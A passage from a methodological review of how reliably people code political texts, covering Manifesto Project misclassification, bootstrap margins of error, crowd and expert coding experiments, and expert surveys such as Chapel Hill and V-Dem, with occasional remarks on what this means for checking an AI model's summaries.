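|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Left | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A manifesto with 30% right statements, 10% left ones and 60% neutral ones has a true score of 30 − 10 = 20. The coder will record 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 28% right statements and 0.1 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16% left ones, which gives a score of 12. Errors on neutral statements cancel out, but the other errors shrink the difference between right and left to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of its true size.

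With this matrix, every party's score shrinks by the same proportion. In the master coding, the two excerpts score 20.5 and −18.1. This coder would on average score them 12.3 and −10.9, reducing the distance between them from 38.6 points to 23.2. Mistakes that favour neither side thus make parties look more moderate and more alike than they are.

Benoit shows such a shift in the project's reliability tests. The test document scored 25.2 in the master coding, but the median coder gave it 5.96. This 19-point gap is large on a scale that in practice runs from about −50 to 50. Errors that favored neither left nor right would have to be very frequent to shrink a score by three quarters, so the coders probably also shared a one-sided habit, such as giving neutral codes to statements coded as right-wing in the master coding.

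Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification in the project's data is "serious and systemic". Their estimates must be more reliable for common categories than for rare ones, since the two excerpts contain a total of 179 statements, an average of about three per category. They recommended a much simpler scheme. Merging categories can never reduce agreement, and if the only choices were left, right and neither, a coder who confused economic growth with Economic Goals would make no error. But researchers who study particular policies need the detailed categories, and a new scheme would break a series of comparable data that begins in 1945. Benoit calls the choice between continuity and better design "the big problem".

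### One coder for each manifesto

The project has never routinely had two people code the same document independently. Volkens says that before the group hired coders, it relied on intensive discussion to keep the coding reliable. *Crowd sourced text analysis* lists the project among several political datasets that other experts could reproduce in principle, but that would take too much time and money to reproduce in practice.

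When each manifesto has only one coder, a change of coder can look like a change of policy. The coder in the example shrinks scores to 0.6 of their true size, so the party gets 12 instead of 20. If a more accurate coder, who shrinks scores to 0.8, takes over at the next election, the same programme will score 16. The party will appear to have moved four points to the right, and no one could tell from the dataset that its policy had not changed.

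In *Manifestos and ideology*, Tarouco, Madeira and Vieira compared the project's results for Latin American parties with those from another coding of the same manifestos. The results differed, and the researchers call the reliability of this kind of hand-coding fragile. They advise users to be cautious and recommend testing agreement between coders.

Li and Fang also checked the consistency of the coding in the project's ordinary data. They sampled 150,000 coded quasi-sentences from 513 manifestos published between 2018 and 2025. Some manifestos repeat a sentence word for word, and the sample contains 590 groups of such repeats. In 161 of these groups (27%), the identical sentences do not all have the same official code.

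Since one person normally codes the whole manifesto, this nearly tests the coder's stability. If all the groups were pairs, a coder who wavered between two codes and chose the usual one 84% of the time would produce conflicts at this rate. The rate is close to the 25% inconsistency Abercrombie and colleagues found when annotators repeated their own work.

Some of the conflicting codes are probably correct, because the right code can depend on the surrounding paragraph. A sentence such as "This cannot go on" might belong under education on one page and under law and order on another. Somebody would have to read the 161 groups in context to separate these cases from inconsistent coding.

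The 27% is also hard to generalise. Li and Fang took every available example of the rarest codes but only a fraction of the common ones, so the share among all repeated sentences could be higher or lower. They left out statements coded 000 and merged subcategories into their main category, which hides some conflicts. Removing the conflicting groups changed the models' accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but only because repeated sentences make up less than 1% of the sample. The rest have no duplicate in the sample that could reveal an inconsistent code.

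### The 2009 bootstrap

The dataset gives one score per manifesto, and for decades it gave no margins of error. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating Words as Data with Error*, supplied them for more than 3,000 manifestos. They treat both the writing and the coding of a manifesto as random processes. A party with a given position could have written a somewhat different text, and a coder could have divided and coded that text somewhat differently.

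Nobody can observe the manifestos that a party might have written, so Benoit and colleagues simulate them by bootstrapping, or drawing repeated samples from the data. Hanretty (2023), in *Taking measurement error seriously when comparing measures of party position*, describes how a computer draws coded sentences at random from the manifesto, replacing each one before drawing the next, until it has a new manifesto. The computer calculates this manifesto's left-right score and repeats the process many times. The standard deviation of the scores is the standard error. The *mp_bootstrap* function, described in R Documentation, applies a version of the method to the project's data and by default makes 1,000 draws from the category percentages.

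For the left-right index, a formula gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. If r and l are the shares of right and left statements and N is the number of statements, then:

standard error = 100 × √[ (r + l − (r − l)²) / N ]

A manifesto with 30% right and 10% left statements has r + l = 0.4 and (r − l)² = 0.04. With 100 statements, the standard error of its right-minus-left score is 100 × √(0.36 / 100) = 6 points. It falls to 3 points with 400 statements and 2 points with 900.

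These margins matter when researchers study how parties' positions change. If a party publishes two manifestos of 400 statements each, and each manifesto's score has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The change in score has to be more than 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Ignoring the errors can also bias later analyses that use party positions to explain something else, because random error in the positions makes their estimated effect too small. Benoit and colleagues show how to correct for this in prominent published work. According to *CMP Random Error Estimates*, a page of replication files, they re-analysed two 2006 articles, one on whether niche parties differ from mainstream ones and the other on the dimensions of politics in the European Parliament.

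The re-coding experiment shows a limitation of the bootstrap, which uses only the codes already in the dataset and doesn't compare them with a second coder's. The coder in the earlier example recorded 28% right and 16% left statements in a manifesto whose true score was 20. If the manifesto had 900 statements, the bootstrap would give a score of 12 with a standard error of about 2.2 and a 95% interval from roughly 8 to 16, well below the true score. Benoit and colleagues say that they estimate only non-systematic error, but this coder's errors are systematic because they always pull the score towards the centre.

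For the same reason, bootstrap errors can make the data look very reliable. Hanretty uses them to calculate a reliability of 0.79 for the logarithmic version of the index, but he divides standard deviations where the formula requires variances. Using variances would raise the result to as much as about 0.95. Such a high reliability is hard to reconcile with coders who match the master coding on half of their codes, unless most of their errors cancel out in the final score.

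### The reply from the project's side

Researchers who work with the manifesto data replied that the critics had paid too much attention to error. Ian Budge, Michael McDonald and Thomas Meyer titled their chapter in *Mapping Policy Preferences from Texts* "Validated Estimates versus Dodgy Adjustments", and it appears in a part of the book headed "Validity guarantees reliability".

That heading follows from a principle Krippendorff also accepts, that data cannot be valid without being reliable. Evidence that the data are valid is therefore also evidence that they are reliable. A scale that put socialist parties to the left of conservative ones in country after country could hardly be noise. But the placements do not always make sense. Hanretty mentions that the data have put the Greek Communist Party on the right.

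McDonald and Budge, in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, argue that one of the two existing assessments of non-systematic error strongly overstates the reliability of the data and the other understates it. They probably mean the 2009 bootstrap and a 2006 book by Klingemann and colleagues, since these are the two works on such error that Mikhaylov and colleagues cite.

The bootstrap overstates the error if parties plan their manifestos carefully, because a party that has decided to spend a third of its text on the economy would give it a similar share in another draft. But it understates the error if coders differ more than random sampling would suggest.

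McDonald and Budge's alternative extends classical test theory, which treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true ones:

reliability = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the observed scores)

The typical error of a single score, known as the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If party scores had a standard deviation of 20, the typical error would be 4.5 points at a reliability of 0.95 and 8.9 points at a reliability of 0.80. McDonald and Budge estimate reliability for the data as a whole and for each party system, and calculate a standard error for every score.

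McDonald and Budge ask how dependable a party's final score is, whereas the experiment by Mikhaylov and colleagues shows how dependable the individual codes are. Both can be right, because hundreds of uncertain codes can add up to a fairly stable total. If all coders shrank scores by the same proportion, the parties would even stay in the correct order, and the scale would agree well with other measures of party position. A check on a model's summary has no such averaging, since it usually concerns what the source says on one particular point.

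### Whether better training would help

Disagreement between coders may also mean that they need better training. Onawa Lacewell and Annika Werner, who helped write the current edition of the project's coding instructions, argue that better training raises agreement. It should certainly reduce some disagreements. A coder who forgets that the codebook puts farmers under agriculture, or who uses Economic Goals when a more specific category fits, will depart from the master coding until someone corrects them.

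The coders in the 2012 experiment had already completed the project's training, so the results show how much disagreement remained after it, but not what a better course would achieve. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign new coders to the old course or a new one, then test both groups on texts that neither course had used. Repeated sentences in manifestos from 2018 to 2025 show that coders still give the same words different codes under the current instructions, but without comparable figures for earlier years, they do not show whether consistency has improved.

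Coders may agree more after training because the trainer, in going through their answers, passed on rules that the codebook does not contain, for instance that any mention of unemployment is about workers. Their agreement would then be poor evidence about the written instructions, as it is when coders confer. Training on the master coding would also teach coders to reproduce Volkens's choices, even where the text supports another reading.

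Comparisons with untrained coders don't settle how much training matters either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* concedes that a trained team would probably have agreed more often than its three coders, who had no practice round and did not discuss their differences. It also compares their labels with those of the original annotators and subject specialists, and finds no systematic sign that the three disagreed with these people more than with each other. This result would be expected if specialists were just as divided as the three coders, but also if they consistently gave the most common reading.

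### From choosing a code to judging a summary

The 2012 experiment measures the total disagreement between the coders and the master coding, which was 53% of the codes for the British excerpt. The coders took the test once and did not correct their answers afterwards, so the irreducible part of this disagreement could be small or could be most of the total.

The released labels could help narrow down the causes of disagreement, because they include 17 codes per statement, far more than most projects collect. If 15 coders chose the same code and the master coding had a different one, the master coding would more likely be wrong. A nearly even split between Labour Groups and Economic Goals would suggest that both readings are defensible, while a code that only one coder used would look like a slip. Researchers would still need the coders' reasons to rule out the possibility that they split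 because the sentence was hard to understand.

Even a good estimate of the irreducible part would not show how often readers disagree about whether a summary is faithful. Coders choose one of 56 codes, but they may find others acceptable too. The master coding puts the National Party's support for full employment under Economic Goals. A coder who chose Labour Groups would be marked wrong, but would hardly object to a summary that listed full employment among the party's economic goals.

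The experiment did not ask coders whether the text supported the master code when their own code differed from it. The average British coder differed from the master code on 56 of 107 statements, or about 52%. If that coder had accepted the master code for 40 of those 56, for example, the disagreement rate would have fallen to 15%. The coder might have accepted many more or many fewer than 40.

Readers can also agree on every code but disagree about a summary. For example, two coders may assign the same two of the seven statements in the New Zealand passage to Labour Groups but disagree about whether two is enough to call the passage strongly pro-labour.

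## Experiments that change the coding task: units, party labels and crowds

The 2012 experiment measured how often trained coders departed from the master coding, but it could not show how much of that disagreement a different task would have removed. Other researchers have changed one condition of the task at a time, by fixing the units in advance, changing the party name that coders saw, replacing a few experts with hundreds of untrained readers, or comparing what texts state openly with what they imply.

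### Splitting the text by punctuation

Coders can disagree about how many statements a text contains before they assign any categories. In the Manifesto Project's reliability test, coders found anywhere from about 120 to about 220 quasi-sentences in the same document, according to a plot in Benoit's lecture slides *Day 6* (2012). If the average was near 170, the standard deviation of 19 means that a typical coder's count was about 11% away from it.

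The project uses such tests to train new coders. *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and colleagues, 2012) mentions that coders who did especially badly received corrections and took the test again, and that the results include only those coders' second attempts. The first attempts presumably varied more.

Even a careful coder will find some boundaries hard to place. The 2001 manifesto of Australia's National Party says that nobody disputes the need for "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The project's coder treated this as one statement about environmental protection. Däubler and colleagues think it could equally be two, with the first half under Productivity. Neither category counts as left or right, but a second neutral unit would still pull the party's score slightly towards zero.

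Däubler and colleagues asked what would happen if coders used natural sentences, which end at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon. Each bullet point also counts as a sentence. Anyone who follows these rules should divide a text into nearly the same units, and a computer can do most of the splitting.

They took 15 manifestos that the project's coders had already divided into 8,481 quasi-sentences and coded by hand. Where a natural sentence contained several quasi-sentences, they gave it one of the existing codes. They tried using the first code, the last code and one chosen at random. In the New Zealand passage on inflation and unemployment, for example, the third sentence contains three quasi-sentences, coded as Productivity, Economic Goals and Labour Groups, and only Labour Groups counts towards the left-right index.

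| Method | Units in the passage | Code for the third sentence | Left-right index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-sentences | 7 | All three, separately | 0 |
| Natural sentences, first code | 5 | Productivity | 20 |
| Natural sentences, last code | 5 | Labour Groups | 0 |
| Natural sentences, random code | 5 | Any of the three | 13 on average |

The choice of rule can move the score of a passage this short by 20 points, but it makes almost no difference over whole manifestos. A results page that Benoit reproduces shows correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between the category percentages from quasi-sentences and from natural sentences, whichever rule was used. The natural-sentence percentages explained 98% of the variation in the original percentages, and the left-right scores also agreed closely.

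The comparison used the same coder's codes on both sides, so it does not show that coders agree more when working with natural sentences. Part of the match is also automatic, because a sentence with only one quasi-sentence keeps its code under every rule. Some coders had broken the project's rules by marking several sentences as one statement. *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011) told recorders to count such a statement as a single natural sentence, so those cases match too.

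Däubler and colleagues say they are interested only in totals, and the simpler unit works for that purpose. But a reader who wants to know what one sentence means loses information. Under the first-code rule, the New Zealand sentence counts only as a statement about wasted productive effort, and its support for full employment and the dignity of labour is lost. A coder choosing one code for that sentence from scratch could defend any of three, so disagreement about where to split the sentence could become disagreement about how to code it.

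Natural sentences have not replaced the older coding unit, the statement. *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025) describes the project's practice of coding statements as still prevalent, although standard language software identifies sentences but not the statements within them.

The choice of unit also affects the error rate. An excerpt from a 1999 Liberal Democrat manifesto for the European elections has 83 natural sentences, but the researchers who used it for training counted 112 quasi-sentences. If a text of that length contained five unfaithful statements, each in a different sentence, the error rate would be 6.0% counted by natural sentence and 4.5% counted by quasi-sentence.

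### Knowing who wrote the text

Coders normally know whose manifesto they are reading. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tested the effect of this knowledge by having ten coders classify 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They assigned party names to the statements at random, so the wording could not explain differences in coding between the names. Coders were more likely to read a statement as favourable to immigration when it was labelled as coming from the Greens and less likely when it was labelled as coming from the radical right, in line with the positions they already associated with those parties.

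Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, found a similar effect in Britain. Their coders read the same manifesto sentences with and without the party's name. When coders knew a sentence came from a Conservative manifesto, they tended to place it further to the right. Benoit and colleagues call these biases slight.

Their example of a sentence open to this effect is a promise to do everything possible to make the public sector more efficient. Suppose a coder thinks the wording is equally likely to mean a plan to cut spending, which is right-wing, or a plan to improve services, which is neutral. If the coder believes that Conservatives usually mean cuts and Labour usually means better services, the coder will choose the code based on the party name. If two manifestos of 100 statements each contain the same ten sentences of this kind, the coder would add ten right-wing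 statements to the Conservative total and none to Labour's, putting the parties 10 points apart on the left-right index.

The coder in this example has reasoned sensibly about what each party probably meant, but researchers treat the codes as evidence from the text alone. If they use the scores to find out whether the parties differ, part of the answer comes from what coders already believed.

Hiding the party's name keeps coders' expectations about the party from influencing their judgments, but it also removes context that can help clarify a vague promise. Readers should know the name when they are asked what the party intended. There is reason to hide it when they are asked whether the text supports a summary, because a checker who expects a radical-right party to oppose immigration may accept a summary that says so even if the manifesto doesn't.

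Benoit and colleagues also had experts code 18 British manifestos twice, first reading each from beginning to end and then, about a year later, coding the sentences in random order without being told which text each came from. The two sets of party positions correlated at 0.98, although the codes for individual sentences varied more in random order. This rules out large changes in the order of the manifestos, but not a proportional exaggeration of the distances between them. If party names led experts to place every Conservative text further right and every Labour text further left in proportion to its position, the correlation would still be perfect.

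### Experts who disagree about single sentences

The largest comparison of experts with untrained readers uses the same 18 manifestos, which contain 18,263 natural sentences and cover the Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat parties at six elections from 1987 to 2010. Benoit and colleagues replaced the Manifesto Project's 56 categories with a much simpler scheme. Readers first decided whether a sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither. They then used five-point scales to rate economic sentences from very left to very right and social sentences from liberal to conservative.

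Four to six experts coded each sentence, working through the sentences in order. They were political scientists and doctoral students, some of whom co-wrote the study. The same six experts coded all 5,444 sentences of the 1987 and 1997 manifestos, and a published table shows how they divided over the first question, which had three possible answers.

| Experts who chose the most popular area | Sentences | Share |
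|---|---|---|
| All six | 1,890 | 35% |
| Five | 1,326 | 24% |
| Four | 1,460 | 27% |
| Three or fewer | 768 | 14% |

The experts were unanimous on barely a third of the sentences, even though they had only three options. For 421 of the sentences in the last row, three of the six experts chose "economic policy" and the other three chose "neither".

Two experts picked at random chose the same area 68% of the time, and the agreement ceiling is 80%. Nobody asked the experts to check their answers, so some of the remaining 20% must come from careless mistakes. The table therefore does not show how much of the disagreement is irreducible.

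The counts in Benoit and colleagues' table give a kappa of about 0.46 for the choice of policy area. They report a much more favourable 0.93, using a version of kappa for more than two coders, but the same table rules this out. When six experts divide on a sentence, at most two thirds of the possible pairs agree, which happens when the split is five to one. The experts divided on 65% of the sentences, so agreement between pairs cannot exceed 78% overall, and kappa cannot be higher than that agreement.

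### Why averaging works for documents

Benoit and colleagues then gave the same sentences to 1,488 online workers in 49 countries, who made 215,107 judgments. The workers saw one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side and no party name. Each sentence from 1987 and 1997 received at least 20 judgments, and most of the others received about five.

Individual crowd workers were less consistent than experts and used the ends of the scales less often, but the two groups placed whole manifestos in almost the same positions. In Benoit and colleagues' plot of the 18 texts, crowd and expert estimates correlated at 0.96 for economic policy and 0.92 for social policy. Both groups also recorded Labour's sharp move to the right between 1987 and 1997.

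To see why this happens, each judgment can be written as the sum of three parts:

judgment = true position + shared bias + individual error

Individual errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel when researchers average many judgments. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the average of n judgments has a standard error of s / √n. Suppose s is 1 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average of five readers' judgments of a single sentence then has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is too large to separate a moderately left-wing sentence from a neutral one. A manifesto of 1,000 sentences, each read by five people, yields 5,000 judgments. If 2,000 of these concern economic policy, the standard error of the party's economic position is 1/√2,000, or about 0.02.

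Benoit and colleagues checked this by drawing smaller random samples from the sentences with at least 20 judgments. The uncertainty of the manifesto scores fell steeply up to about five workers per sentence and only slowly after that. About 15 workers per sentence gave the same precision as the expert panel. These numbers apply to long documents, and Benoit and colleagues warn that short ones would probably need more judgments per sentence.

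The results were also repeatable. In another test, workers looked for statements on immigration in eight British manifestos from 2010. The job took five hours and cost $360. A second run two months later produced party positions that correlated at 0.93 with those from the first. Workers classed 280 sentences as about immigration in the first run and 264 in the second.

In a third test, workers scored speeches from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies in six official translations. The scores from any two languages correlated at 0.92 or higher. In every language, the scores separated the speakers who later voted for the subsidies from those who voted against.

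Crowds are less practical for very large collections. Benoit and colleagues argued in 2016 that the supply of workers was practically inexhaustible, but Benoit (2025) says crowd coding is hard to scale because a single document typically needs dozens of coders.

### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging does not reduce a bias that readers share. If every reader places sentences 0.2 points too far to the right, the average will be off by that amount whether there are five judgments or 5,000, and the larger sample will only make the wrong figure look more precise. Benoit and colleagues themselves state that averaging works only if readers do not share a bias. They compare their method to a case Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of fairgoers' guesses came close to the true weight of an ox. Unlike the ox's weight, a manifesto's position cannot be measured directly to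 check the average.

The nearest substitute is a comparison with other readers. The crowd's average scores for individual sentences were not systematically higher or lower than the experts'. But both groups worked from the same instructions, so a misleading definition of "left" would have affected both. The selection of workers also favoured agreement with the experts. Workers had to answer eight of ten test questions correctly to start, and keep their accuracy on further test questions at 80% or above to stay. The correct answers were the experts' unanimous codes. This was a reasonable way to exclude careless workers, but it would also have excluded people who read those sentences differently from political scientists. The independent expert surveys that Benoit and colleagues used as an outside check are stronger evidence. Their party placements correlated with the expert coding at 0.91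 on economic policy and 0.82 on social policy.

Adding more readers and taking a majority vote cannot settle the meaning of a sentence that divides competent readers, and neither can adjudication. If half of all competent readers think a sentence is about economic policy, a thousand of them will split roughly 500 to 500. The researcher will know the size of the split more precisely but will still have two readings.

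A model's summary would contradict thousands of judgments if it said Labour did not move to the right between 1987 and 1997. But a claim about what a party promises in one sentence can be checked against only a few judgments, and these often conflict.

### Explicit and implied content

Agreement between readers also depends on what researchers ask them to find. Content analysts distinguish manifest content, which is visible on the surface of a text, from latent content, which a reader has to infer. Niemann-Lenz, Dittrich and Scheper (2023), in *Coding quality in manual content analysis*, compared the two using 300 German tweets about abortion.

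Four communication students coded all the tweets after an hour of training. Another 150 people, recruited through an online platform, coded 30 tweets each without training, so each tweet had 15 crowd judgments. Both groups answered five questions per tweet. Three were about manifest content: how many question marks the tweet contained, how many exclamation marks, and whether it mentioned abortion law. Two were about latent content: whether the writer was for abortion, against it or neither, and whether the tweet was mainly factual or mainly emotional. Two of the researchers had coded the tweets beforehand to provide a standard.

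| Question | Students who matched the researchers | Crowd workers who matched the researchers | Agreement among students | Agreement among crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 94% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Exclamation marks | 91% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Mention of the law | 91% | 86% | 91% | 84% |
| Writer's position | 83% | 74% | 73% | 67% |
| Factual or emotional | 18% | 22% | 52% | 49% |

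Niemann-Lenz and colleagues conclude that coders handled manifest categories adequately and latent ones inadequately, but their figures are more mixed. Trained students matched the researchers on 83% of their codes for the writer's position, which is a latent category. Coding failed outright only on the question about emotion.

Difficulty may explain part of the failure on emotion, but coders and researchers also seem to have disagreed over what "emotional" means in the codebook. Coders matched the researchers only about a fifth of the time, although they agreed with one another about half the time. If they had only two answers to choose from, they could have matched the researchers half the time by guessing. The two groups must have applied the category differently, perhaps even in opposite ways. Feedback did not solve the problem, even though the software told coders after every five tweets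 whether one of their recent answers matched the researchers'. A clearer definition might remove much of the disagreement, but adding coders would not.

The punctuation counts also help estimate how much of the disagreement comes from simple slips. The number of exclamation marks in a tweet is not open to interpretation, so a mismatch means that somebody miscounted. Between 6% and 11% of the students' counts differed from the researchers'. If slips were about as common when students judged the writer's position, they would account for roughly a third to two-thirds of the 17% of answers that did not match. The rest would come from unclear rules, different leanings or tweets that support more than one reading. This estimate is rough because counting and interpreting may produce slips at different rates.

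Niemann-Lenz and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, but some values are inconsistent with the percent agreement they report. On a yes-or-no question such as whether a tweet mentions the law, 91% agreement allows an alpha of at most about 0.82, but they report 0.96 for the students.

The type of question accounted for most of what the statistical model could explain about whether coders' answers matched the researchers'. Adding the coders' age, gender, education and two personality traits barely improved the model. However, the survey did not measure coders' own views on abortion, which are the views most likely to affect how they read these tweets. The students' better results on the writer's position may come from their training or their education, since the two groups differed in both.

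### Which disagreements went away

Punctuation rules can remove almost all disagreement about where units begin and end, and they hardly change a manifesto's overall score. Hiding the party's name prevents coders' expectations about that party from influencing their coding, but it also removes some context. Averaging across readers removes individual error from the position of a long document, including slips and any leanings that differ between readers and balance out.

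Simpler categories helped less than critics of the 56-category scheme might have hoped. Six experts with only three options still disagreed on 65% of the sentences. Biases shared by all readers also remained, and coders and researchers still understood "emotional" differently. None of these experiments had readers explain their choices or correct their mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from slips, unclear rules or sentences that can be read in more than one way.

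## Expert surveys of party positions

The readers in these experiments all worked from the same sentences. In an expert survey, political scientists place whole parties on numerical scales using general knowledge rather than a set text. If their placement of a party differs from its manifesto score, one of the two may be wrong, or the experts may have judged something other than the manifesto.

### Placing parties without a text

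The Chapel Hill Expert Survey has covered European parties since 1999, longer than any other expert survey. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 609 specialists rated the positions of the leadership of 279 parties in 31 countries for the seventh and latest wave, in late 2024.

On economic policy, experts give each party a number from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020), the codebook for the previous wave, explains that parties on the economic left want government to play an active role in the economy, while parties on the right want it to do less. The experts can draw on speeches, votes in parliament, news coverage, the party's record in office and its manifesto, and can weigh these as they like. A party's published score is the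 mean of the experts' answers. The organisers contacted 1,803 experts for the 2019 wave, and 421 completed the survey, including only two each for Luxembourg and Cyprus.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects expert ratings of parties and countries. For the first version of its party dataset, V-Party, 665 experts rated 1,955 parties in 169 countries in January 2020. The ratings cover elections from 1970 to 2019, and at least four experts usually rated each party at each election, according to QoG, a catalogue of political data. V-Dem's *Country-Party-Date* (2022) lists version 2, from February 2022, as the current release.

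V-Dem updates its country ratings every year, and its March 2026 release scores 179 countries for 2025. More than 5,000 experts have contributed to these ratings, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). The project aims to have at least five experts answer each question about a country, and at least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents. It avoids recruiting people with close ties to parties or senior officials. Most questions offer a few ordered answers. The question about violence between civilians at elections, for example, has five, from widespread violence to none. Experts also state how confident they are in each rating.

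### The same ranking with different scores

Two experts can both place one party to the right of another but differ in the score they give each party. Researchers who study ratings therefore distinguish reliability from agreement. Raters are reliable if they order and space the parties alike, and they agree if they give each party the same score. This meaning of reliability is narrower than the one used in the study of text coding.

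Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, studied how disagreement affects the Chapel Hill data. In an example in their *Appendix* (2018), three raters place three parties on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

All three raters put A two points to the right of B, and B two points to the right of C, so their reliability is perfect. But rater 1 considers C slightly right of centre, while rater 3 puts it on the extreme left.

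The usual measure of agreement, r_wg, compares the spread of the scores with the spread that would result from random answers:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the experts' scores) / (variance expected from random scores)

If experts picked each of the 11 possible scores equally often, the variance would be (11² − 1) / 12 = 10. Party A's scores of 10, 8 and 4 have a variance of 9.33, so r_wg is 1 − 9.33/10, or about 0.07. The value is the same for B and C. Kappa and alpha summarise agreement over a whole set of items, but researchers can calculate r_wg for one party on one question to find the parties that divide experts.

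Researchers often call values above 0.7 strong agreement and values below 0.5 weak. The 0.7 threshold is lenient, since experts can reach it on an 11-point scale when their placements have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Random answers are also an unrealistic baseline, because experts who know little about a party tend to place it near the middle. A baseline that allows for this has an expected variance of 5.8 instead of 10, which lowers every agreement score.

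With that stricter baseline, Lindstädt and colleagues found an average agreement of 0.55 across parties. In the Chapel Hill waves from 1999 to 2010, between 10% and 17% of the combinations of party and question showed no agreement. Agreement varied by question as well as by party. Experts agreed on where to place Germany's Die Linke on the left-right scale and on taxes and spending, but they hardly agreed on its position on multiculturalism or the environment.

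### Correcting for how experts use the scale

When two experts give a party different scores, they may hold different views of the party or use the scale differently. Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented parties or countries, help researchers distinguish these two explanations because every expert who rates a vignette has the same information.

Suppose the three raters in the table also read a vignette about an invented party, and rater 1 gives it 8, rater 2 gives it 6 and rater 3 gives it 2. All three then place party A two points to the right of the invented party, B level with it and C two points to its left. They agree about the real parties, and their scores differ only by a constant shift along the scale. If all three had given the invented party a 6, their different scores for party A would more likely reflect different opinions of it. Some experts also spread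 parties further apart than others do. A single vignette can reveal only a constant shift, so researchers need at least two to detect this difference in spread.

The 2010 Chapel Hill survey included vignettes. *Anchoring the Experts* reports limited evidence that experts in different countries used the economic scale differently. In *The European Common Space*, Bakker, Jolly and colleagues used the same vignettes to link countries and place parties from across the European Union on one scale.

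V-Dem has used vignettes since 2015/2016, and they now cover nearly all its expert questions. About 12% of its experts also rate at least one country besides their own, which provides another way to compare experts' standards. V-Dem uses these comparisons in an item response model, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each country's position and each expert's use of the scale.

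The model assumes that every country has a true position on a continuous scale, which each expert perceives with some error. The expert then turns that perception into one of the available answers by means of personal thresholds:

perceived position = true position + expert's error

Suppose a question has four answers, numbered 0 to 3, and two experts both perceive a country at 0.4 on the underlying scale. One expert's thresholds for moving up to the next answer are −1, 0 and 1, so that expert answers 2. The other's thresholds are stricter, at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so that expert answers 1. The model can estimate these thresholds from the experts' other ratings and treat the two answers as descriptions of the same situation.

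The model also estimates how large each expert's errors usually are. If the country's true position is 0.4, an expert with the first set of thresholds and a typical error of 0.5 will answer 2 about 67% of the time. With a typical error of 2, the same expert would give that answer only about 20% of the time. The model defines reliability as 1 divided by the typical error, so the expert's reliability is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. More reliable experts have more influence on the country's score.

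V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty with each estimate. For example, it gives the United States 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy index for 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 68% interval from 0.51 to 0.62.

The model can adjust for a difference in knowledge as if it were a difference in standards. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings. Only country of origin did so consistently, with experts rating their own countries more harshly. They may have higher standards for their own countries, or they may know of abuses that outsiders miss. If an expert always gives lower ratings than the others because of such knowledge, the model will still tend to adjust those ratings as if the expert were using the scale more strictly.

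### Which experts are reliable

*What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the reliability of V-Dem's experts was related to their backgrounds, their knowledge of democracy and the way they answered. It used reliability estimates for six V-Dem questions, on subjects such as the harassment of journalists and the independence of opposition parties. More than 3,000 experts had contributed to the dataset by then.

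The clearest result was that, among experts who changed their ratings at least once, those who varied them more were more reliable on all six questions. Marquardt and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign of attentiveness. Experts who reported more confidence in their ratings were more reliable on five of the six questions. Experts who lacked basic knowledge of democracy, having rated Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic, were less reliable on four. Age, type of employer and the number of ratings an expert had made had little or no consistent relationship with reliability.

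Marquardt and colleagues were particularly concerned about gender because most V-Dem experts are men. If women perceived some aspect of politics differently, the model could rate them as less reliable for holding an equally valid minority view. They found no consistent pattern. Women's estimated reliability was somewhat lower than men's on two questions, on harassment of journalists and how officials justify their decisions, and about the same on the other four.

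The concern applies to any minority of experts, because the model estimates reliability from how closely experts agree with others who rated the same cases. Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge that reliability differs from accuracy, which they could not measure. If four of five experts miss a change that the fifth correctly notices, the model will give the fifth a lower reliability estimate. More confident experts may therefore be better informed or more familiar with the prevailing view.

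### How the averaging rule changes the result

The Chapel Hill organisers publish the mean of the experts' scores, which can mislead when experts disagree. Lindstädt and colleagues point out that errors at the ends of a scale can go in only one direction. If a party's true position is 10 and five experts give it 10, 10, 10, 8 and 7, the mean is 9, while the median, or middle score, is 10. Means therefore tend to make extreme parties look more moderate, especially when uninformed experts choose the centre.

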